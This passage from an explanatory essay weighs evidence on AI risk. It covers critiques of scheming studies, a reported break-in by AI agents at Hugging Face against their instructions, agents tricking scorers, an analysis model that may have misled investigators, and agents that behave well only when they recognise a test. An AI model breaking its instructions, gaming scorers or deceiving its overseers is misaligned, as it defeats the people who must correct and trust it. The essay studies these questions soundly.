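These are good criticisms of the studies. Many of the studies were not severe tests, because they would probably have produced alarming results even if no model had any lasting goals of its own. But the criticisms don't show that AI systems are safe, and Summerfield and colleagues say they are not claiming that scheming by future systems is impossible "or even unlikely".

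Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the Hugging Face incident. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents, their instructions prohibited what they did, and the investigators counted how common the behaviour was instead of relying on a few striking cases. But it wasn't an experiment, so there was no matching group of agents given only tasks they could complete. The investigators also inferred the motive largely from the agents' written reasoning, and researchers dispute how well such text reflects what produces a model's behaviour.

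Wijk and colleagues report other limits. They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact what they published. There was too much material to read, so they left most of the analysis to an AI model that had taken part in the break-in. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. These limits are a reason for caution about the motive, though they don't cast doubt on whether the break-in happened.

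### Why a year without catastrophe changes few minds

Suppose Nadia thinks that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and Leo thinks the chance is 0.01%. If a year passes without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.9999, or about 0.98. Someone who started by giving each view a probability of 50% would now give Nadia's 49.5%. It would take about 115 years without a catastrophe to bring the odds on her view down to 1:10.

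As with the years of good behaviour, the ratio is close to 1 for people who expect little danger until systems are far more capable than today's. A year without catastrophe would count against a forecast that gave catastrophe a 50% chance that year, but few people make such forecasts.

People may also disagree about whether a year was quiet. Nadia could describe the break-in at Hugging Face as a company losing control of its agents. Leo could reply that Hugging Face shut them out within days and that nobody died.

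### Observations that would separate the rivals

Some forecasts of AI capabilities now differ enough to test. The AI Futures Project says that at the pace of *AI 2027*, systems should complete tasks of about three working weeks (about 120 hours) with 80% success by the end of 2026. That is some 35 times the experts' median forecast. To reach it from the figure METR reported in May, the time horizon would have to double about every six and a half weeks. A result of five or ten hours would therefore be strong evidence against the original scenario, though not against a version that runs a few years later. The AI Futures Project expects that even at the end of 2026, it will be hard to be highly confident about whether AI will take over AI research in 2027.

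People can also say in advance what they would conclude from a result. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gave eight experts and ten superforecasters several hypothetical test results, and asked them how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change in each case. If two people would each give the same answer whatever the result, even a well-designed test can't settle their disagreement, but a test is worth running if their answers would change with the result.

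Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to choose research teams at random and give some more researchers and others more computing power. If extra researchers achieve little without extra chips, computing power is a bottleneck. This experiment would be expensive, so they suggest using AI systems as the extra researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether AI speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. This is also relevant to the fourth claim, because people need time to correct mistakes.

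Wijk and colleagues had to leave out the most useful questions about unintended behaviour: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. If training rewarded agents for tricking scorers, researchers could remove that reward, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

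Researchers could also follow Summerfield and colleagues' advice and add control conditions, giving the same agents tasks that are possible or tasks with no scorer to trick. An overeager agent should then have no reason to break the rules. Suppose an overeager agent would still break them in 2% of trials, and an agent with lasting unwanted goals in 30%. If an agent breaks the rules in such a trial, the odds on lasting unwanted goals against overeagerness rise from 1.1:3 to 5.5:1. If it behaves well, they fall only to about 0.8:3. Many good results would lower the odds much further, but only if the agent can't tell that it is in a test, because an agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass any number of trials.

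No safe experiment can show that powerful AI would cause a catastrophe, but people can observe whether fixes last. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which engineers can find and fix mistakes. Their view gains support if each fix also works on the next, more capable generation of systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares gain support if the same misbehaviour keeps returning in forms that are harder to detect. Recurring misbehaviour would be more informative than lasting fixes, because Yudkowsky and Soares already expect some methods to work until systems are powerful enough to take control.
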